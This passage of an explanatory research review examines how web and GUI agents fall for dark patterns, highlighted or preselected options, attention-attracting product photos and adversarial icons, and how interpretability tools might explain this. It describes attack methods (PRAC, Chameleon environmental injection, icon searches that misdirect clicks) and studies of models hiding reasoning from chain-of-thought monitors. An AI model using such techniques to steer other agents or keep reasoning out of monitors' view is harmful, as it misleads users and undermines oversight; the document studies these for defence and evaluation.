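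To find out which parts of a pattern matter, Ersoy and colleagues made eight versions of a pop-up for a premium subscription. Some changed mainly its code, some mainly its appearance, and some both. The code changes cut the susceptibility of Browser Use, another of the agents, by 42%, while the visual changes left it the same. This is consistent with the agent reading the pop-up mainly through its code. But the code changes also cut the agent's task success by 83%, so it may have been less susceptible only because it got stuck more often.

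Another agent, DoBrowser, completed no tasks with any of the three kinds of change, and the visual changes stopped it from falling for the pop-up at all. Three agents showed no effect because they had always failed this task and never fallen for the pop-up. Ersoy and colleagues ran each version only three times per agent, so these results only hint that obstructive patterns work better when the agent can understand them. One version, for example, made the buttons harder for an agent to interpret by replacing their text with pictures of the text, whereas a pre-ticked box can work even if the agent doesn't understand it.

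Turning vision on or off can also show how a pattern reaches the agent. With screenshots, Browser Use and WebArena became more susceptible, DoBrowser became less susceptible, and all three completed fewer tasks. Cuvin and colleagues also found that the model GLM-4.5V fell for 45% of patterns when given only the accessibility tree and 65% when given a screenshot with numbered marks. It failed outright less often with the screenshot, so some of the increase may come from the model getting further into the task.

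Sometimes an agent triggers a pattern almost by accident. Browser Use, running without vision, ignored an advertisement for donations on a news site when it was the only pattern on the page, but clicked the donation button when three kinds of pop-up were also active. In the recording, it opened several pop-ups at once and clicked on things behind them with no clear strategy, so the click isn't evidence that the agent found the appeal persuasive.

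Newer models still fall for these pages. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, on TrickyArena. The model fell for 29.5% of the patterns shown alone, and for at least one pattern in 54.4% of the cases with several.

### Warnings and extra steps

Warnings can help diagnose a failure. If telling an agent to distrust countdown timers stops the timers from influencing it, the agent could presumably see them and had been giving them weight. If a warning about hidden extras doesn't help, the agent may still be missing them, or noticing them and doing nothing.

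Cuvin and colleagues tested two kinds of warning on four agents. A general warning, which described every type of pattern, cut the patterns' average success rate from 74.7% to 62.7%. A specific warning, which named the type of pattern on the page, cut it to 46.1%. Both helped most against urgency and social proof, and the specific warning cut urgency's success rate to less than a fifth of its original level. The warnings helped less against patterns that take several actions to avoid, even when the pattern was correctly identified.

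The second warning is a flawed diagnostic because, for urgency and social proof, it also included an instruction to pick any other item, which revealed the correct choice when only two air fryers were on offer. The researchers also always supplied the warning for the right type, which would require a perfect detector in practice. The general warning had neither advantage and still helped mainly with the same two types, so the difference between types is probably real.

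Yang and colleagues tested two defenses for GPT-5.6 Luna on TrickyArena's single-pattern pages. A general warning adapted from DECEPTICON cut the agent's susceptibility from 29.5% to 17.0%. Their own tool, which checks for unwanted consequences before each action and corrects the page first, for example by removing a warranty, cut it to 4.5%. Because the tool both detects the problem and does the extra work of correcting it, the result can't show whether the agent had failed to notice the problem or failed to do that work.

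Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, gave six agents 16 tasks, each on a website with one dark pattern, and recorded separately whether the agents noticed the pattern and whether they avoided it. They counted an agent as aware if it explicitly recognized the pattern or called the element deceptive in its reasoning, and judged avoidance from its actions. No agent showed awareness on more than six tasks, and most showed it on three or four.

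Yet all six agents avoided the patterns based on urgency, scarcity, social proof and shaming. Tang and colleagues found little sign that the agents did so deliberately. The agents tended to choose the first or cheapest item, which happened not to be the one the pattern promoted. For instance, GPT-4o avoided an emotional appeal, but explained only that it was taking the first reasonably priced item. With a different page layout, the same habit could have led the agents to choose the promoted item.

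Agents also sometimes noticed a problem and did not act on it. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both mentioned a pre-ticked box for sharing personal information and left it ticked. One explained that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". In another task, Claude 3.7 saw a duplicate item in the cart and checked out anyway. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the agents putting the instructed task ahead of anything that requires extra steps. The quotation could also mean that the agent mistook the ticked box for a completed step of the task. In either case, the agents had already noticed the box, so making it brighter would probably not have helped.

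### Prominence and preselection

*Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested visual prominence and preselection on the same choices. Its benchmark, VAD-Bench, gives agents tasks that require a permission, such as access to one photograph. The agent can grant the minimum the task needs, grant something broader or refuse. Some pages highlight an option, some preselect it and some do both. The table shows results reported in November 2026 for three models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The figures are for tasks with one permission and show how often, in percent, each model granted exactly the minimum.

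| Page | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna, told to check itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 82 | 72 | 88 | 100 |
| Broad option highlighted | 40 | 20 | 64 | 100 |
| Broad option preselected | 38 | 12 | 46 | 100 |
| Broad option highlighted and preselected | 26 | 12 | 40 | 98 |
| Refusal preselected | 82 | 52 | 90 | 100 |

Without the self-check, the models still completed at least 92% of the tasks on the pages that favoured the broad option, so measuring only task success would not have revealed the problem.

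When the page highlights the broad option without preselecting it, an agent can only end up with that option by selecting it, so it can't have overlooked the option. GPT-6 Luna's drop from 88% to 64% is therefore good evidence that it gave some weight to the highlighting. Preselection is harder to interpret because an agent that leaves the broad option in place may have missed it or may have treated the default as a recommendation. Wang and colleagues conclude that defaults are more disruptive than prominence, but each figure comes from 50 pages, and for Qwen2.5-VL the difference is one page.

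The pages that preselected refusal help explain the results on defaults. An agent that accepted every default would have refused access and failed these tasks, but GPT-6 Luna completed all of them and chose the minimum permission 90% of the time. It can evidently change a default that blocks the task, though it often leaves one that grants too much access and blocks nothing. However, it may have missed the setting at first and looked again only because the task was blocked. Qwen3.5-9B completed only 58% of these tasks.

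The self-check required the model to work out the narrowest permission the task needed and compare its choice with that. This almost eliminated GPT-6 Luna's errors, which suggests that the model could already read and understand the options. With the same instruction, the two Qwen models still had error rates of 26% to 52% on the pages that favoured the broad option. They may have trouble working out which permission is enough.

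GPT-6 Luna's weakness also depended on the task. When a task needed two permissions, highlighting the broad options had no effect, and highlighting and preselecting them together lowered its score only from 100% to 80%.

### Sorting a successful manipulation

These results suggest a way to classify a manipulation that a search has found. The agent may have noticed it and given it weight, noticed it and misjudged what it does or whether it matters, or missed it. The steps are:

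1. Run the agent on a control page without the element, and set aside runs in which it got stuck or never reached the relevant page.
2. Make the element more conspicuous, without changing its wording or what it does.
3. Change the content in a way that ought to affect the decision, such as raising the price of the warranty from $5 to $500.
4. State plainly what the element does and that the user doesn't need it.

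| Change | Noticed and weighed | Noticed and misjudged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More conspicuous | Effect stays or grows | Little change | Effect shrinks |
| Different content | Choice follows the content | Depends on the mistake | Little change |
| Plain statement | Effect may persist | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks only if the agent reads the statement |

The agent's visible reasoning can suggest which explanation to test first, but each verdict needs further versions of the page to confirm it.

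If the agent seems to have weighed a banner, researchers can move the banner to the other air fryer and see whether the agent switches its choice. They can then lower the first air fryer's price to measure how much the banner matters relative to price. Both versions of the page should show the two products on the same screen, so that the agent doesn't miss one of them.

When an agent misjudges something, the important comparison is between misleading and accurate information on otherwise identical pages. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) uses pairs like this, changing only the evidence in a chart and keeping the task steps, available actions and scoring the same. Another version of the page should make the mistake easier to undo, for instance by letting the agent remove a warranty in one click instead of three. If the agent then removes it, the extra work probably stopped it before,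 as Tang and colleagues suspect.

If the agent seems to have missed a pre-ticked box that adds a warranty, one version of the page should start with the box empty. If the agent ticks it, it has noticed the box and apparently wants the warranty, so it was wrong to conclude that the agent had missed it. Another version can list every charge next to the final button. If the agent now goes back and removes the warranty, it had probably missed the box in the original version.

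On the same page, an agent may miss the box in some runs and misjudge it in others. In the earlier example, making the warranty box impossible to overlook reduced the box's success rate from 66% to 15%. In the remaining 15% of runs, the agent saw the box and left it ticked, and only the plain statement and the easier removal can help explain why.

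## Comparing the results with interpretability methods

Changing a page can show that an orange background makes GLM-4.1V click a laptop more often, but not how the model gets from the pixels to the click. Researchers can study that with several interpretability methods, which need different degrees of access to the model.

| Method | What it measures | Access needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
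| Search over pages | Whether a change to the page changes the choice | The agent's choices | It leaves the mechanism unknown and misses changes nobody proposed |
| Visible reasoning | The reasons the model writes down | The written text | The real cause may not be in the text |
| Attention weights | How much one token draws on another | The model's internals | A token with a high weight may not affect the choice |
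| Attribution maps | How much a slight change to each pixel or word would change the output | Gradients | A large change may have a quite different effect |
| Internal features | Whether a concept is present in the model's activity and, with an intervention, whether it matters | The model's internals | The model may not use the concept, or the intervention may work by an unusual route |
| Translation into text | Which words correspond to the model's internal state | The model's internals | Some of the words are spurious |

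Of these methods, only the search can measure effects on a commercial agent's choices without access to its weights. The others are mainly useful for explaining the effects the search finds.

### Visible reasoning

A model's visible reasoning contains useful evidence. Developers often have one model monitor another's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI found in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* that monitoring the reasoning worked far better than monitoring only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned longer were also easier to monitor.

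How much we can trust this evidence depends on whether a model needs to write down its reasoning and whether it can keep things out of what it writes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) examined both questions for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release. They conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

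According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out content when researchers told them to, though this was still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

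In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By November, OpenAI researchers were less optimistic. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting text, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their control over what they write. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, but they call their measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, and a model that can leave something out won't necessarily do so.

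For a shopping agent, the growth in unwritten reasoning probably changes little. Picking a laptop from a page is much easier than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so even older models could probably do it without writing anything down. The tests of control also differ considerably from this case, because nobody tells a shopping agent to hide its preference for orange. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use. An agent that never mentions the background may also not represent it as a reason. Either way, the lack of a mention is poor evidence that the background had no effect.

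Seip and Hein tested whether written reasoning mattered to the effect of product photographs they had altered to attract attention. When the prompt asked for a thought before each action, Qwen3-VL chose the altered product in 93.3% of runs. When the prompt asked only for the action, it chose that product in 80.8% of runs, compared with about 20% for unaltered photographs. Kimi-VL, another openly available model, chose the altered product in 97.7% of runs when asked for thoughts and 98.9% when asked only for actions. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on anything these models wrote, and reading their thoughts would have been a poor way to find its cause.

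### Attention weights and attribution maps

Researchers have argued for years about whether attention weights explain a model's output. The best-known dispute began with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), in which Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied small networks that classified texts, such as film reviews. Removing the words with the highest weights often changed the output less than removing other words. Jain and Wallace could also replace the weights for a given text with very different ones and get almost the same prediction.

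Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this test was too easy, because a trained network might never produce those substitute weights. They trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention. This worked to some extent, but the new weights were less informative, since a simpler classifier that had to use them did worse than one using the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding an alternative doesn't discredit the original. On some of the datasets, however, a network with equal weights on every word did about as well as one with learned weights, so the learned weights could hardly have been important there.

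Both papers studied networks with a single attention layer. A web agent's model has dozens, and each layer mixes information between tokens. After a few layers, the vector at the position of a laptop's photograph may also contain information about its price. A heat map over the photograph would then suggest that the model is using the picture when it is partly using the price.

Attribution maps try to measure the effect of each part of the input on the output. The simplest kind uses gradients. If S is the score of one laptop minus the score of another, the attribution of input number x_i is

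x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

The gradient ∂S/∂x_i is the change in S per unit of a very small change in x_i. It measures reliance better than an attention weight does, but it can be wrong about larger changes. Suppose a laptop's score rises with the strength of its reviews, r, up to a maximum of 1, so that S = min(1, r). If r is 3, the gradient is 0, which suggests that the reviews are irrelevant. But deleting them would lower the score from 1 to 0, and a search that tried this would find the effect. Averaging the gradient over all values of r from 0 to 3 gives ⅓, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct answer, 1. However, this method requires choosing a starting point, and it is not obvious what a web page "without" its layout should look like.

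Some saliency maps depend little on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, which mostly traced the edges of objects. Such a map would outline a product photograph whether or not the agent relied on the photograph.

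Seip and Hein approached attention from the other direction. They didn't use it to interpret a choice, but searched for changes to a photograph that would increase

attention on the target photograph / attention on the whole screenshot

The developers of PRAC (preference redirection via attention concentration) write that "we impose attention to drive the output". Their search raised a product's selection rate from about 20% to 84%, more than a search aimed directly at the written output did. When a plain request to choose the product was printed on the photograph, the rate reached only 35.5%. On a mock booking site with eight listings, PRAC raised the average selection rate from 11.2% to 50.5%, though Qwen3-VL chose the target 89.4% of the time and GLM-4.6V only 25.5%.

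Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had earlier found similar evidence in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, which compared a successful attack with a failed one. The model's attention was concentrated on the altered image in the successful attack but spread over the page in the failed one. Their method, Chameleon, therefore rewards attention to the image as well as the desired output. It reached only 31.1% in Seip and Hein's shop, which Seip and Hein attribute to its changing the target's position and the competing products at every step. The result is therefore a poor test of whether attention matters.

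PRAC shows that a photograph made to attract attention can also get chosen, but this doesn't explain ordinary choices, for three reasons. One is that changing the pixels changes the content of the photograph's tokens as well as the attention they receive. A token's contribution depends on both, so some of the effect may come from the content. A cleaner test would leave the photograph unchanged and set the attention weights inside the model.

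The size of the change also matters. Suppose that on normal pages each of five products gets between 15% and 25% of the visual attention, and that an altered photograph gets 80%. The effect of going from 20% to 80% is weak evidence of the effect of going from 20% to 25%.

An agent's attention on an ordinary page may result from a preference it already has. An agent that has already settled on a laptop might attend heavily to that laptop's tokens while writing its answer. An attention heat map would look the same if the attention had caused the choice.

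Researchers could test this with Seip and Hein's shop, because agents there consistently favoured some unaltered products over others. If attention explains those preferences, the favoured products should receive more of it, and equalising attention across the products inside the model should even out the agents' choices.

### Feature visualization

The closest relative of the search is feature visualization, which also looks for inputs that produce a strong response. But it measures the response of one unit inside the network, such as a single neuron, where the search measures a choice. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made the method widely known with *Feature Visualization* (2017). It usually starts from random noise and uses gradients to adjust the pixels, so as to

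maximize a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activity for image x, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For some units in image classifiers, the resulting image shows dog faces or curved lines.

The penalty is necessary because the result often looks like noise without it, but it also makes the picture partly reflect the researchers' idea of a natural image. The image editor in *Visual Persuasion* similarly influences what its search can find. Some of the model's apparent preferences may therefore come from the penalty or the editor.

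Synthetic images of what activates a unit can be less informative than ordinary photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people images that strongly activated a unit and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it. People were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% of the time after seeing natural photographs. Since guessing would give 50%, the synthetic images did help, but less than photographs that researchers could look up.

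Feature visualizations can also be misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues built networks that behaved normally on real photographs but whose feature visualizations showed patterns the researchers had chosen. They added a small circuit that responded only to the synthetic images feature visualization produces. They also found that unmodified networks process these images quite differently from natural ones.

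A search over web pages can have the same problem. Its final picture is an extreme case, and the agent may process a chair on a clifftop terrace differently from the chairs in a normal shop. Researchers could check for this by collecting unaltered product photographs that the agent strongly prefers and seeing whether they share the features the search found. This would take little work, and the results of Borowski and colleagues suggest that the unaltered photographs may be easier to interpret.

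One clear advantage of the search is that the agent has chosen every picture that wins. Interpretability methods can find a unit that responds to sunsets, but that unit may have no influence on what the agent buys.

### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron is often a poor unit of analysis because superposition makes it respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions in the model's activity instead. At each layer and token, this activity is a vector h of thousands of numbers.

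A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a concept from this vector. To look for "orange background", a researcher would collect h from many pages with and without one and fit weights w and a constant b so that

w · h + b

is positive for the orange pages and negative for the others. If the probe works on new pages, the information is present in the model. The model may still not use it. It probably also represents the website's logo, which a probe could detect just as well.

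Steering tests whether the model uses a direction by adding it to h, or subtracting it, while the model runs. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines steering with probing. A probe could tell from an object's internal representation whether the question referred to that object. To test whether this affected the answers, the researchers ran each image twice with different questions, took the difference between the object's two representations, and averaged it over many images. They steered with this average and concluded that the representations play a causal role in the model's answers.

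The most relevant results for web agents are in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model, tasks on live websites and a list of the actions available on each page. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't include.

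A probe could detect many of these errors before the model wrote anything. Given one invented action and one valid action, the probe ranked them correctly 80% of the time. Steering with a probe from a slightly later point corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. Both results suggest that the mistake is determined early.

But the direction depended on the prompt's format. When Aghzal and colleagues presented the action list as numbered text instead of in the JSON data format, the probe became much less accurate and steering much less effective. A probe for orange backgrounds could fail in the same way if it had learned the layout of one shop, so researchers should test it on pages with a different design.

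Probes and steering require researchers to name a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody has named. It learns a large collection of directions d_i and rebuilds each vector from a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

Most of the strengths f_i are zero for any given input. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each direction most and give it a name such as "discount" or "sunset".

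*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that the collection of features may not include the concept a researcher is looking for. Aghzal and colleagues had a similar problem. When they applied an existing autoencoder to the action lists, the features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly corresponded to unrelated words. They suspect that autoencoders trained on ordinary text miss concepts that arise only when a model acts, such as keeping track of a goal. Finding no "orange background" feature would therefore be weak evidence that the agent ignores the background.

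### Translating activity into text

Some newer tools try to express the model's internal state in words. The oldest of these, the logit lens, treats the activity at an intermediate layer as if it came from the last layer, which gives a ranking of possible next words. In an Eiffel Tower example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the model's layer 20 activity at the word "Tower" gives "France" as the top word and "Paris" as the third. Aghzal and colleagues used the logit lens on their web agent and found that its invented actions often reflected a plan, such as searching, that the page didn't support.

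The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, turns activity at an intermediate layer into words. It does this by estimating how changes at that layer usually affect the output, averaged over many texts, instead of treating the layer as if it were the last. Some texts give very noisy estimates. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activity, mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but they present the work as preliminary.

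These tools have become more important as written reasoning has become less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but has moved towards research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activity into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

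Such a tool could suggest why a feature influences a shopping agent. If the lens gives "sponsored" or "recommended" at the position of the laptop with the orange background, the agent may be treating the colour as a badge. A researcher could test this by adding a note to the page saying that orange marks items the user has already viewed. If the effect disappears, that supports the badge explanation. Otherwise, the word may have been one of the spurious ones, or the model may have represented the idea without using it.

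### Combining a search with internal tools

Automated search and interpretability methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. Many interpretability methods need pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs, and a search produces such pairs. A search can't find the mechanism behind a choice, but interpretability methods are designed to find it.

To make a matched pair, the researcher takes a winning page and removes changes until only one remains, such as the orange background. The pages with and without this change should have the same text, layout and screenshot size, so that each token on one page has a counterpart on the other. The agent's earlier actions should also be the same.

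Aghzal and colleagues tried to make pairs by deleting the valid action the model had chosen. This produced an invented action only 38% of the time, and the two runs became impossible to compare after a single step. A search avoids the low success rate by keeping only changes that affect the choice, and comparing just the next action avoids the need to compare later steps.

The usual tool for locating the difference between two runs is activation patching, which copies part of the model's activity from one run into the other. In an example from *PatchLens*, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If the user copies in the layer-20 activity from the word "Tower" in another run, the model answers "Paris". *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses the same method on models that control robots.

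For the laptop, let m be the log-odds that the agent picks it. Suppose the agent does so 28% of the time with a white background and 66% with an orange one, so that m rises from −0.94 to 0.66. The researcher runs the white page again, but at one layer and position replaces the activity with that from the orange page. The share of the effect that this restores is

(m_patched − m_white) / (m_orange − m_white)

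If m_patched is 0.26, the agent picks the laptop about 56% of the time, and the share is 1.20 / 1.60, or 75%. Patching the whole card in the first layer would restore almost all of the effect, but only because this is nearly the same as changing the page. It is more interesting to see where the effect goes in later layers, for example from the background to the laptop's title, and then to the position where the agent writes its answer.

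Each patch needs its own run, so testing every combination of 40 layers and 1,000 image tokens would take 40,000 runs for one pair of pages. Attribution patching takes less compute because it uses gradients to estimate all the effects together. It can be wrong about large changes for the same reason an attribution map can, so researchers should run real patches to check the largest effects it estimates.

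Suppose patching identifies a particular layer. For many pairs of orange and white pages, the researcher takes the difference in that layer's activations, then averages these differences to get a direction. Subtracting this direction on new orange pages should lower the laptop's click rate towards 28%, and adding it on white pages should raise the rate towards 66%. A random direction of the same size should do neither. The researcher can then check whether the same direction also accounts for the effect of a larger card or a badge. If it does, the agent probably relies on something like prominence, which orange, a larger card and a badge can all produce.

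Success at this stage can still be misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) discusses a case, from work by Makelov and colleagues, in which a patch changes the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activity consists of three numbers:

- a is 1 on orange pages and 0 on white ones, but nothing later in the model uses it.
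- b is 0 on every normal page, but would raise the laptop's score if it weren't.
- c is 1 on orange pages and 0 on white ones, and does raise the score.

The laptop's score is b + c, so the orange page, with (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 1), scores 1 and the white page, with (0, 0, 0), scores 0. The colour affects the score only through c, since b is 0 on both pages. If the researcher patches only the direction that combines a and b equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2, the white page becomes (½, ½, 0) and scores ½. The patch then seems to explain half of the effect, even though it leaves c unchanged.

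A researcher can also make the opposite error. If the model holds two copies of the information and needs only one, removing either copy has no effect, and the researcher may conclude that neither matters. Removing several candidates together helps to avoid this mistake. Examining unaltered pages also helps. If the direction is part of how the agent normally chooses, its strength should vary between ordinary listings and help to predict which one the agent picks. The number b would fail this test because it never varies.

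Several groups have done parts of this procedure, but it is unclear whether anyone has done all of it on a web agent. Seip and Hein used the model's internals to guide their search for changes to a page, but not to explain the search results. Aghzal and colleagues applied probes, steering, autoencoders and patching to a real web agent, but did not use a search to supply the pairs.

Their results also suggest that the difference will be hard to locate. Patching showed that the action list mattered, but not which part of it. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element earlier and could recover the answer from its own history when the researchers corrupted the list. The best adjustment to specific components fixed only 8.9% of the invented actions, far fewer than steering did, which suggests that the computation is spread over much of the model. An orange background may be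 easier to trace than an invented search box because the researcher knows exactly what differs between the pages. If patching finds no clear location for the background's effect, the researcher will still have shown that it changes the agent's clicks, but not how.

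## Testing whether the findings hold for other models

A search finds interface features that affect its evaluator. Testing the same changes on other models shows whether they affect only the evaluator or many models. A developer can correct a quirk in one model, but a weakness shared by many models affects shoppers who use any of them.

Success on several models is still not conclusive. Models from different companies may agree because they learn from many of the same web pages, or because some are fine-tuned versions of the same open model. A proposer that makes the same suggestions in every search can also create agreement.

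Transfer can also be partial. In one test in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, GPT-4.1 rewrote a mouse pad's title after seeing which products it had bought as a shopping agent. The new title raised the mouse pad's share of purchases by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, by 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4, and by a statistically insignificant 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 may have responded well to its own style of writing.

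### Harmless icons on 19 models

*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* describes a much larger test, using 885 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites, each paired with an instruction that pointed to one element. A search added harmless icons to make the model click in the wrong place. Qwen3-VL-Plus proposed what to add and where, and a program fetched the closest match from a collection of real icons. The rules limited how much an icon could overlap or resemble the correct element.

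The researchers ran the search against two models trained to operate screens, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-7B, and tested both sets of icons on 19 models. The table shows how often, in percent, at least one of up to 15 attempts made a model miss an element it had originally clicked correctly.

| Model | Built on | Random icons | Icons tuned on UI-TARS | Icons tuned on GUI-Owl-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
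| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude | 3.2 | 22.2 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL | 5.5 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL | 7.6 | 33.0 | 34.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | Qwen3-VL | 10.1 | 33.4 | 37.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | Qwen2.5-VL | 23.4 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| OpenCUA-32B | Qwen2.5-VL | 29.3 | 56.5 | 59.0 |

The searched icons were 3.5 to 6.9 times as effective as random ones on the most robust models, but only about twice as effective on GUI-Owl-7B and OpenCUA-32B. These ratios are approximate because the random figures are based on up to 15 icons in total, while the search could add up to three per attempt. But the advantage doesn't depend on the extra icons, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a miss rate of about 22% within six searched icons.

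Switching between the two sets of icons changed the miss rate by an average of 1.0 point across the 19 models, and by at most 4.0 points. The researchers conclude that the icons exploit ambiguities that don't depend on the model. They count eight model families, but 18 of the 19 models are Qwen models or fine-tuned versions of them. Both models used in the searches are too, and the proposer is also a Qwen model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is therefore the only test of transfer to an unrelated family. It was the hardest model to mislead, but its miss rate still rose from 3.2% to 22%, which is good evidence that the icons affect more than Qwen models.

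The strength of the effect also varied within model families. Among the Qwen3-VL models, the miss rate fell from about 38% at 2 billion parameters to 25% at 32 billion, but OpenCUA-32B missed more often than the 7-billion-parameter version. Researchers therefore can't assume that an effect measured on a small open model will be equally strong on a larger one.

A model that misses its target may have clicked on something other than an added icon, so a miss alone doesn't prove that the icon attracted the click. To check, the researchers continued some searches after the first success and counted later clicks on the added icons. UI-TARS clicked an added icon in 22.7% of later attempts when the icons were tuned on UI-TARS itself, and in 20.0% when they were tuned on GUI-Owl-7B. For GUI-Owl-7B, both figures were about 16%. With random icons, each model did so in under 1% of later attempts.

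UI-TARS missed the correct element in about 58% of later attempts, whether the icons were random or tuned on it. Some screens are evidently easy to get wrong, and counting misses alone would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of icons. The check covers only two closely related models. The search also kept changing the icons between attempts, so the result shows that tuned icons keep attracting clicks, but not that the same icon does so repeatedly.

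### Shared weaknesses or a shared proposer

The two sets of icons may have worked equally well because the models share weaknesses, or because it hardly mattered which model the search ran against. The second explanation has some support, since UI-TARS and GUI-Owl-7B each missed slightly more often with icons tuned on the other model than with icons tuned on itself.

The design makes some of this similarity inevitable. In the first round, the proposer sees the screenshot, the instruction and the location of the correct element, but has no feedback from either model on that screen. The first-round icons in the two sets should therefore work about equally well on any third model. They account for 7.0 of the 22.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 23.9 of the 51.7 for GUI-Owl-7B. In every round, the proposer's instructions also contain the same six strategies, most of which involve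 imitating something already on the screen.

UI-TARS's miss rate depended more on which model proposed the icons than on which model was used in the search. When the icons were tuned on UI-TARS, its miss rate ranged from 30.5% with Gemini 3 Flash as the proposer to 42.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same proposer, changing the model used in the search moved UI-TARS's miss rate by 0.3 to 2.8 points.

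Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also about 5 points better than Qwen3-VL-Plus at misleading Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers suggest that a model's proposals match its own weaknesses. But Claude's proposals also raised the miss rates of UI-TARS and GUI-Owl-7B by 5 to 9 points, so Claude may simply be better at making proposals.

In one useful control, the researchers kept the proposer's icon descriptions but placed the icons at random. UI-TARS then missed in 27.4% of cases, compared with 33.0% for the full method and 7.6% for random icons. The icon's appearance therefore seems to matter more than its exact position. However, all four proposers used the same six strategies, so swapping proposers can't show how much the findings depend on those strategies.

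The overall miss rates don't show whether the same icons mislead different models. Suppose the icons mislead UI-TARS on 33 out of 100 screens and Claude on 22. If the failures are unrelated, about 7 screens will mislead both by chance. If every screen that misleads Claude also misleads UI-TARS, the overlap will be 22. But even a large overlap could mean only that some screens are difficult.

A better control would test Claude on icons proposed for the same screen, comparing those that misled UI-TARS with those that didn't. If both groups mislead Claude equally often, nothing learned from UI-TARS's feedback applies to Claude. If the icons that misled UI-TARS also mislead Claude more often, the two models probably share a weakness. Repeating the comparison with a proposer that uses different strategies would show whether the result depends on the original six.

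### Restaged photographs on nine models

Cherep and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the evaluator in every search, then tested the final photographs on nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash. The first two columns of figures show percentage-point gains in choice probability. The last two show the percentage of times each model chose the final photographs from two search methods, CVPO and VisualFeedbackDescent, when the methods competed.

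| Model | Zero-shot edit over original | Further gain from CVPO | CVPO chosen | VisualFeedbackDescent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.7 | 19.1 | 76.1 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0 | 17.3 | 72.6 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 34.7 | 16.4 | 77.1 | 60.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.4 | 15.9 | 76.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9 | 15.0 | 74.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.7 | 13.8 | 76.6 | 56.1 |
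| GPT-5.2 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 67.2 | 62.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2 | 14.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
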